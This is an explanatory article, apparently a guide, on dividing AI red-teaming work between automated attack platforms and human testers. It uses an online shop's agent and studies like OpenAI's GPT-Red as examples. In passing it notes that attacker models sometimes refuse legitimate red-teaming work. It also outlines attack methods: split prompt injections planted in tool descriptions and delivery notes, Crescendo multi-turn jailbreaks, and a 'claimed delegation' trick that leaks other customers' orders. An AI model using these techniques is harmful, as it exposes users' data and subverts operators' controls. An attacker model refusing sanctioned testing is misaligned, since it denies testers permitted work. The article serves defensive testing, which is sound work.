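For its comparison, OpenAI reused the 2025 prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Each competitor controlled part of one email, file or web page that an agent was about to read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the user from noticing. Competitors could watch how the agent responded and revise their attack before submitting it. The 464 competitors shared a $40,000 prize pool, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity.

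According to OpenAI's paper, the researchers recreated these scenarios, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 and improve them. The human attackers made no second attempt, so the comparison used the attacks they had already written.

It is unclear what the 13% measures. OpenAI's announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, but the competition's data suggest that people did better. Dziemian and colleagues released a benchmark with 109 attacks that had beaten GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any one scenario. Since 109 / 9 is about 12.1, people must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios, nearly a third of the 41 in the benchmark.

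OpenAI's paper describes the same comparison in terms of average attack success rate, so the 13% may be the share of stored attacks that worked on GPT-5.1. If OpenAI used the whole benchmark, only 109 of the 2,679 attacks, or 4%, came from people who had beaten that model, and the rest had beaten other models. If OpenAI used only some of the scenarios, the mismatch could have another explanation.

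The human attackers had other disadvantages. The organizers added GPT-5.1 late, and it received fewer attempts than the other models. They also hid the models' names, so competitors couldn't look up a model's known weaknesses. Successes across the competition were still accumulating at a roughly steady rate when it ended, which suggests that people would have found more with more time.

OpenAI also tested a third attacker, GPT-5.5, which is a general model without GPT-Red's special training. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without trying it out first, it did about as well as people. It did much better once it could query GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did better still. Much of GPT-Red's lead therefore seems to come from adapting its attacks to the target, since most of the stored human attacks could not be adapted this way.

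SiliconANGLE (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-Red outpaces its human counterparts. OpenAI's researchers are more careful in their paper. They note in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better, and they write that people may "find novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red."

The result still matters to anyone running a continuous platform. After an update, the platform has a known goal, a known place to put the attack and a target it can query as often as needed. In that situation, GPT-Red was far more effective than a library of human attacks, on scenarios and goals different from those in its training. The ratio of 84 to 13 probably overstates its lead over skilled people with time to work on the same model.

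### Who chose the goals

In all three studies, the organizers chose the goals. The people and programs in the first study had to trigger a particular action from a public benchmark, Crucible's users had to extract a particular secret, and the 2025 competitors knew which harmful action to cause. None of the studies tested whether an attacker would notice that an important goal was missing.

The online shop could make a fairer comparison on its own agent. It could give the platform and three hired testers the same 30 goals, the same release and the same information. Both sides should have the same budget in money, since a program's queries are much cheaper than a person's. Suppose the platform achieves 24 goals and the testers 18, with 15 in common:

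| | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| Platform only | 9 |
| Testers only | 3 |
| Both | 15 |
| Neither | 3 |

The platform achieved six more goals than the testers, but the testers found three weaknesses that it missed. The testers should also have some time to attack the agent without a list of goals. If they find that the agent will tell one customer what another has ordered, that may matter more than any of the 18 successes.

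### New attack methods and new kinds of harm

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the fullest cases for human testers, drawing on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. It argues that people are still needed to decide which risks matter, combine weaknesses across a system and judge specialized or sensitive answers. The team also relies heavily on automation, and built the open-source tool PyRIT because there were too many products to test by hand.

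Since 2025, automated platforms have narrowed the gap with human red teamers in inventing attack methods and carrying out attacks that take many steps. At large developers, the gap caused by attacker models refusing to help has also narrowed. The gap has narrowed less in finding weaknesses that involve a whole system. People still have a clear advantage in identifying new kinds of harm, in expert and cultural judgment, and in recognizing failures that nobody has defined.

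Automated attackers used to be poor at inventing methods. In *Advancing Red Teaming with People and AI*, OpenAI observed that these attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran a search that used encodings, foreign languages and fake system logs, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy.

The best evidence of progress is that GPT-Red found an attack method that imitates the target's own reasoning. OpenAI describes the method as independently novel when GPT-Red found it, but people were using the same general idea at the 2025 competition, where Dziemian and colleagues counted it in nearly 14,000 attempts. This suggests that automated attackers can now find strong methods themselves, but not necessarily methods that people would miss.

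To find a new kind of harm, an attacker first has to realize that something is harmful. To test whether a persuasive language model could run scams, Bullwinkel and colleagues jailbroke one, gave it advice on persuasion and connected it to software for recognizing and producing speech. This created an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. They could not have gotten the idea for this test from a benchmark, because benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already described.

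*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) similarly finds outside testers most useful when a model gains a new ability, such as editing part of an image or running code. At that stage, nobody has enough experience to know what a good benchmark would measure. The testers' findings can later become automated tests.

Models can help people come up with attack goals. OpenAI used GPT-4 Turbo to brainstorm goals for an attacker, but its published examples, such as asking how to steal a car, are variations on a harm that people had already chosen. OpenAI also had to add self-copying to its attackers' goals before the attackers found injections that spread like a worm. A 2026 model might be able to propose such a goal itself, but these examples aren't evidence that it can.

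Some harms don't involve an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying their gender, sent each prompt 50 times and labeled the people in the images by hand. They think a harm is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when it follows a deliberate attack. A platform that only attacks the shop's agent would miss cases where an ordinary customer asks about returns and gets the wrong deadline.

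### Expert and cultural judgment

Language models can judge simple questions well, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and dangerous weapons, and several of the team's operations needed subject experts. The tone of an answer about a chemical process may not show whether it would help a criminal, since an alarming answer may be useless and a dull list may contain the one step the criminal was missing.

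Translation raises a similar problem. The Microsoft team tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' safety training was only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four have huge amounts of text online, and the team says languages with less text need further study. A platform can automatically translate an attack into any of these languages, but the translated test keeps the original idea of harm, while what counts as an insult, a threat or a political provocation also depends on the country.

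Conversations with people in distress are especially hard to judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues posed as users who had lost a loved one or were thinking about self-harm. They worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that separate acceptable responses from risky ones. They argue that only people can assess the full range of ways users might interact with a system.

Automated platforms seem to have narrowed the gap with human red teamers in repeated testing, but not in the judgments behind the tests. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, simulated conversations revealed a drop in acceptable responses about self-harm. A platform can repeat such conversations after every change, which would be slow and distressing work for people. But it can't reliably set the standard for an acceptable response, or detect when that standard doesn't suit a particular culture.

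### Long attacks

Automated attackers have improved a lot at attacks in which an agent takes many actions. The attacker that OpenAI trained for its Atlas browser steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. DTap-Red, Chen and colleagues' attacker, can plant several instructions in different places and combine them into one attack. In the shop, for instance, it might change a tool description to tell the agent to trust notes from the warehouse and then put the harmful instruction in a delivery note, and each part might look harmless by itself.

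Long conversations are harder because the attacker has to respond to each of the target's replies. Automated tools can already run the standard multi-turn attack. PyRIT includes Crescendo, which begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a forbidden one. GPT-Red is still weak at long conversations, although OpenAI included some in its training.

The 2025 competition covered only single-turn attacks, so the comparison between GPT-Red and people doesn't show which is better at attacks that take several messages. A person might do much better than GPT-Red at befriending the shop's agent over 30 messages, but neither the 84% nor the 13% would reflect that.

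### Weaknesses in the whole system

Real attackers can exploit any part of an application. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the application write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote the prompts by hand and had to understand how the application's parts worked together.

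They also found a flaw outside the model. A video-processing application used an outdated version of a common program for handling video files, so an attacker could upload a specially made file and reach internal parts of the company's network. Making the model more resistant to malicious prompts would not have fixed this.

Automated attackers usually work within much narrower limits than human red teamers. OpenAI's training let GPT-Red change one tool response or a small set of files. In the 2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to turn off the filters that normally surround their models so they could test the models alone. The shop's platform runs the agent with fake tools, so its tests can't reveal that the real refund tool accepts the same refund twice.

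Some of this gap has closed. GPT-Red's attack on the office vending machine worked on the real system, even though GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of the model and software behind it. DTap gives an attacker many entry points across its simulated services. Government testers also use automation to test whole systems. According to OpenAI's account of its work with US and British government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The testers used both manual and automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Some reports led OpenAI to fix its software or policy enforcement, and others led it to retrain its classifiers.

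In these examples, though, people chose which system to attack and what access the attacker would have. Automated attackers are getting better at exploring a system someone has already mapped. Finding the forgotten video program still depends on ordinary security testing, which a platform built around prompts may not include.

### Failures that the judge doesn't recognize

An automated attacker learns only from the successes its judge can recognize. Suppose an attack gets the shop's agent to cancel another customer's order. No refund goes through and the agent reveals no address, so both of the shop's checks pass. The platform records a failed attack and may never try it again. A person reading the transcript would see the problem immediately.

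Judges can also reward useless attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, a defense meant to stop attackers from making a model output a chosen phrase. Their trained attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, since models tend to echo repeated text. The high score was almost no evidence of whether the defense worked. The researchers checked all their reported successes by hand to rule out such tricks.

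In the same team's competition, participants could appeal to a human judge when the automatic check gave a wrong verdict, an advantage that the success rates don't reflect. An automated attacker normally accepts the verdict and changes its approach, even if the attack worked.

Program checks have narrowed the gap for outcomes a team can specify in advance. The shop could go further by comparing its simulated database before and after each attack and flagging every change the customer's request didn't require. That would catch the canceled order without a rule about cancellations. It wouldn't catch a harmful sentence, such as a false promise about a warranty, so people still need to read some transcripts the platform marked as safe.

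### Attacker models that refuse to attack

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents Dreadnode's red-teaming agent as a way to give testers more time to think. Given a goal, the agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 prompt transformations and 130 scoring methods, runs the tests and writes a report. Dreadnode says this cuts weeks of work to hours. The agent's high success rate against Llama Scout does not show that it finds more than a skilled person would.

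The agent also has a weakness that human testers rarely share. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model running it sometimes refuses legitimate red-teaming work because it classifies the tester's goal as harmful. Strongly safety-trained models are most likely to refuse on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, where a missed failure could be very serious. Dreadnode's attacker in the Llama Scout tests was Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

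Large developers can use attacker models that don't refuse to attack. OpenAI used an internal model without the usual refusals in its early experiments, then trained GPT-Red specifically to attack. Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker from a model with no safety training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues mention using uncensored versions of powerful models. Outsiders seldom have access to such models, so they may have to choose a willing attacker over a more skilled one. Microsoft Research's CART experiments showed that the choice of attacker can greatly change the measured failure rate.

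Refusals can also make an untested risk look safe. Suppose the shop plans 20 attacks in one cell of its grid, but the attacker model refuses to write 15 of them and the other five fail. If the platform records this as no successes in 20 tries, the shop would conclude with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at most about 14%. With only five actual tries, the rate could be as high as 45%. The shop should count refusals separately and give the 15 missing attacks to another model or a person.

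## Dividing the work between the platform and people

The online shop can run hundreds of attacks overnight but can afford only about 30 hours of skilled human testing a month. It should use those hours for work the platform does badly. The comparisons between automated attackers and people suggest that, as a rough rule, a task suits the platform once somebody has defined the goal, the attacker's access and a reliable check for success.

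Nasr and colleagues similarly write that new attacks in computer security come mainly from human ingenuity, except where the attack is a fairly simple search problem, such as cracking passwords. Getting a refund above $100 from the shop's agent becomes a search problem once people have decided to limit the attacker to sending messages and to judge success by the refund log.

| Task | Who should do it | Example |
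|---|---|---|
| Replay | Platform | Run last year's refund attacks on the new release |
| Variation | Platform | Rewrite a known attack in 50 ways |
| Breadth | Platform | Try every attack style on every listed harm |
| Fixed goals with checkable outcomes | Platform | Redirect a parcel in the simulated order system |
| Choosing threats | People | Decide whether a customer's order history is sensitive |
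| Exploring new features | People | Use a new delivery tool without a list of goals |
| Judging disputed cases | People | Decide whether a vague promise about a warranty is harmful |
| Auditing the judge | People | Read conversations that the judge marked as safe |

The choice of threats limits every later step of testing. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a red team hired by a bank. Lockpicks help the team test the building, but they may make employees suspicious and spoil a test of whether staff can be tricked. A platform that only sends chat messages is also suited to some threats and not others. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* puts test execution fifth, after setting objectives, understanding the system, identifying threats and designing scenarios.

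Judging is easier to divide between the platform and people. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, a benchmark in which the security lab Irregular has models try to hack real phones, databases and networks. Automated checks score the mechanical parts, human experts make the judgment calls, and a scoring agent compares transcripts with standards based on examples that experts have graded.

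For disputed cases, the shop could copy the rules of GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, where three randomly assigned judges review each entry and two must approve it. If each judge is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. The vote helps much less when all three lack the same knowledge. Three shop employees could all miss a dangerous error about a medicine, so that case needs a pharmacist.

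Auditing takes more reading than people tend to expect. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 conversations as safe in a month and a person reads 100 of them at random. If none of the 100 contains a failure, the 1,000 could still contain up to about 28 failures, at 95% confidence. At three minutes each, the 100 conversations take five hours to read.

### From one human finding to 35 tests

Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for changing delivery details, and a hired tester spends an afternoon trying it. She tells the agent she is collecting a parcel for a neighbor and asks what is inside, and the agent tells her. Nobody had listed this harm, so the platform has no goal that would lead it to test for it and no check that would detect it.

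The platform first repeats her conversation 20 times on the same release, and the agent reveals the order eight times. The platform also runs 20 conversations in which the customer asks about the same parcel without giving a reason. The agent refuses every time, so the claim to be acting for somebody else seems to matter.

The agent treats a customer's claim to act for another person as permission to see that person's order, a pattern the tester and an engineer name "claimed delegation." They add a row for disclosed orders and a column for the new pattern to the coverage grid.

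They also need an automatic check, and can adapt one that Irregular uses to detect whether a model has escaped a phone's browser. Irregular installs an app with a unique name that the browser should not be able to see. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits. The shop can likewise put invented product names and other unique details in its fake orders, then search the agent's replies for them.

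Next, the attacker model writes 60 variants. They combine five claimed relationships (such as relative or colleague), four details to ask for (such as the contents or the price) and three ways of asking: in one message, over several messages, or in another language. A person reads all 60 and rejects 25:

- Nine are near-copies of other variants.
- Seven use a fake account that really does have permission to see the order.
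- Five depend on information that an outsider wouldn't have.
- Four ask yes-or-no questions, which the automatic check can't mark.

That leaves 35 valid tests, of which 14 succeed within ten tries on the current release. The shop keeps the other 21 because a later update could make the agent vulnerable to them.

The engineers get 25 of the valid tests to use in training or repair. The shop holds out the other ten, which are the variants that unfold over several messages, so that similar tests aren't split between the two sets. It must also keep these ten out of the platform's attack memory, or the attacker could write near-copies that the engineers would then see.

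These invented results show how many tests succeed after two attempts at a repair:

| Version | 25 training tests | 10 held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 10 | 4 |
| Reworded instructions | 1 | 3 |
| Order tool limited to the customer's own account | 0 | 0 |

The reworded instructions worked well on the kinds of requests the engineers had seen, but hardly at all in longer conversations. As with the refund limit, changing the tool is the better fix, although it may also block customers with a legitimate reason to ask about someone else's parcel.

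Ten held-out tests are too few to measure the remaining risk from one pattern. Even if all ten are independent and the agent passes every one, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%. But if the shop processes one finding like this a month, it will have 120 held-out tests after a year, enough for a useful comparison across patterns.

The tester's original conversation and the 25 training tests join the regression suite. At ten tries each and five cents a try, they add $13 to the cost of a full run. The finding might take ten hours of human work, including the tester's afternoon, but people don't have to repeat that work at every release.

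### The labor behind an automated platform

The platform and test collection of DTap, the simulated services used to attack agents, took more than 16,000 expert hours to build. Chen and colleagues' team of 17 red-teaming specialists worked on them over 20 months, averaging about 940 hours each, or roughly 11 hours a week. The team also spent $120,000 on API credits, which pay for calls to hosted models.

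The collection has 6,682 tasks, so the average is about 2.4 expert hours and $18 in credits per task. The hours also cover building the platform, so writing a single task probably took less. At $100 an hour, the experts' time would cost $1.6 million, more than 13 times as much as the credits.

For the 3,876 red-teaming tasks, DTap-Red, the automated attacker, refined the attacks, and people then reviewed them for quality and practicality. People also designed the judge for every task by hand. Once the tasks and judges exist, anyone can run them on a new agent with little extra work. The shop can reuse some of them, but its staff will need to write tests for its own refund rules and order system.

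### A contest, a network and a manual

Three arrangements from 2026 organize human work differently. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for leading AI developers, relaunched its public contest platform, the Arena, on October 20. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes an indirect prompt injection competition with $300,000 in prizes.

Contestants need more technical skill than they used to. The top performer on the original Arena, which opened in 2024, was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents are harder to set up, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company has responded with beginner challenges, training certificates and a way for top performers to join real testing projects.

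The Arena's rules require a person to operate each AI agent being tested. Gray Swan bans anyone it catches ignoring an agent's misbehavior. The company supplies the simulated environments, checks with outside help whether an agent could escape from them, and monitors what the agents do. It also runs private contests for AI developers, where vetted testers sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes test models without their usual safeguards.

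Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* handles human findings much as the shop does. The public contests supply attacks, the company's researchers write benchmarks, and the company runs new models on those benchmarks. It keeps the benchmark items private to keep them out of training data.

The tracker also includes a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models over 12 days. Of those messages, 2.8% produced a break, and only 1,179 people, about 26%, broke any model. Many of the others may have tried only briefly, but the figures suggest that a buyer shouldn't conclude much from one tester who finds nothing. The average of more than 1,200 messages per person suggests that some contestants used scripts.

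Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026 and is using it to build a network of specialists who can take part directly in the company's red teaming. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, many of the highest-risk failures require expertise in a subject, language or region that no internal team can fully cover.

Microsoft has also given money to 18 university labs on six continents, without setting any deliverables. Pistorius (2026) reports a gift of $25,000 to the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports receiving the same amount. If every lab received $25,000, the total would be $450,000. A $25,000 gift pays for little research, and some of the labs study how AI can help defenders, so the gifts are not a substitute for hiring testers. The specialist network is more relevant to a test platform, but Microsoft's announcement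 doesn't include the network's findings or explain how they would become automated tests.

The red teaming manual that OWASP published in October 2026 divides the process into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes the phases in the draft released for public comment. During planning, a team sets objectives, gathers people with the right mix of skills and agrees on rules. During attack surface mapping, the team identifies every point where somebody could reach or influence the system, and where trusted and untrusted parts meet.

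Those early phases depend mostly on people. Tools can do more during exploitation, and in the persistence phase they can check whether a planted instruction survives into the next conversation. The draft's reporting measures include the attack success rate and the false-positive rate.

Remediation connects the manual to a continuous platform because the team turns successful attacks into automated regression tests. The team also adds a way to detect each confirmed attack once the system is in use. For claimed delegation, the shop could add an alert for any attempt to open an order from another customer's account.

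### A schedule for the shop and for a large laboratory

The right schedule depends on how often the system changes and how much harm it could do. This one is a starting point:

| When | The shop | A large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| After each change | The platform runs a sample of the regression suite, and an engineer reads new failures | The platform replays old attacks and runs a trained attacker on each candidate model |
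| Every week | Staff spend two hours on disputed verdicts | A permanent red team explores new features, and subject experts settle disputes |
| Every month | Staff spend five hours auditing the judge and eight exploring the agent without a list of goals | People audit the judge in each language and risk area |
| Every quarter | An outside tester works for three days | Outsiders compete to break current models, and the laboratory refreshes its held-out set |
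| Before a major release | The platform runs the full suite and a second attacker, and a person tries every new tool | Specialists test new abilities, and independent evaluators review the evidence |

The shop's regular human work comes to about 30 hours a month, less than a fifth of a full-time job. If money is short, the shop should cut automated tries before unscripted exploration, because more tries at known goals won't reveal a goal that is missing from the list. People should also examine a new tool before its release, even if the next monthly session is only a week away.

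A large laboratory has more to test and more information to keep confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company has therefore begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This kind of review can cover decisions that a test platform does not, such as why the laboratory released a model after a worrying result.

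### Signs that human work is overdue

One warning sign is a platform that keeps finding successes but no new patterns. Perhaps the agent has no other weaknesses, or perhaps the attacker is stuck. A fresh human tester can help the shop tell which. Suppose the platform knows 12 patterns, and the tester independently finds six, three of which the platform already had. A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a rough total:

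12 × 6 / 3 = 24 patterns

The platform and the tester have found 15 attack patterns between them, so about nine would remain. The method assumes that every pattern is equally easy to find, but both sides tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low.

The shop should also worry if outsiders succeed more often while the platform's ASR stays level. If outside testers achieve 4 of 40 goals in one quarter and 12 of 40 in the next, with similar skill and time, they have probably found methods the platform lacks. The shop should add these methods to the attack library and back-test them on the earlier release.

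A real incident outside the coverage grid is the clearest sign that people need to revisit the list of threats. For example, a customer might complain that the agent revealed an order when the grid has no row for orders. One serious incident is enough to justify revisiting the list, because adding a test for that single conversation would leave the gap in place.

### Questions for a vendor

A small team may prefer to buy a platform or hire a testing firm. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* explains how to tell serious testing from a packaged set of jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarizes the guide's good and bad signs. Several of the questions below draw on that summary, and the others are based on problems researchers have found in automated testing.

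| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What have you found that was new? | An example from testing a similar system | A stock library of jailbreaks, presented as original work |
| What do you test besides text? | Tool calls, stored memory and actions over several steps | Only the model's replies |
| Can we replay a finding? | Logs that reproduce every step of the attack | A screenshot |
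| Who checks severe findings? | A named person with relevant knowledge | The same model that flagged them |
| What does your score mean? | The tries, attacker, judge and severity rule behind it | A single safety grade with no method |
| How often does your attacker refuse? | A separate count for each risk, and a backup attacker | Refusals counted as attacks that the agent resisted |
| What happens to a person's finding? | A dated path into the suite, with some variants held out | A paragraph in a yearly report |
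| Who receives our data? | Stated retention periods, access limits and outside model providers | "We take privacy seriously" |

The buyer should also ask whether its findings will enter a library that the vendor uses for other customers. Sharing gives every customer more attacks to test with, but it could spread details of a weakness that the buyer hasn't fixed yet.

Independence is harder to get from a commercial vendor. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A vendor with many customers can come close to meeting that standard, but it may have another interest in the result. Gray Swan, for example, sells both automated attack software and a product that monitors and protects systems in use. Selling both is reasonable, and a company that attacks systems may be better at defending them. But a buyer should be careful when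 a vendor reports an alarming test result and offers its own filter, and should have someone else test the system with the filter on.

The shop can check many of these answers with a trial. It could give each vendor an old release that runs on fake data and has ten known weaknesses, without telling them anything about the weaknesses. Two of the ten should involve harms that aren't on any public list, such as claimed delegation. A vendor that finds only the other eight could still run the shop's repeated tests well, but the shop would need to hire someone else to look for new attack patterns.
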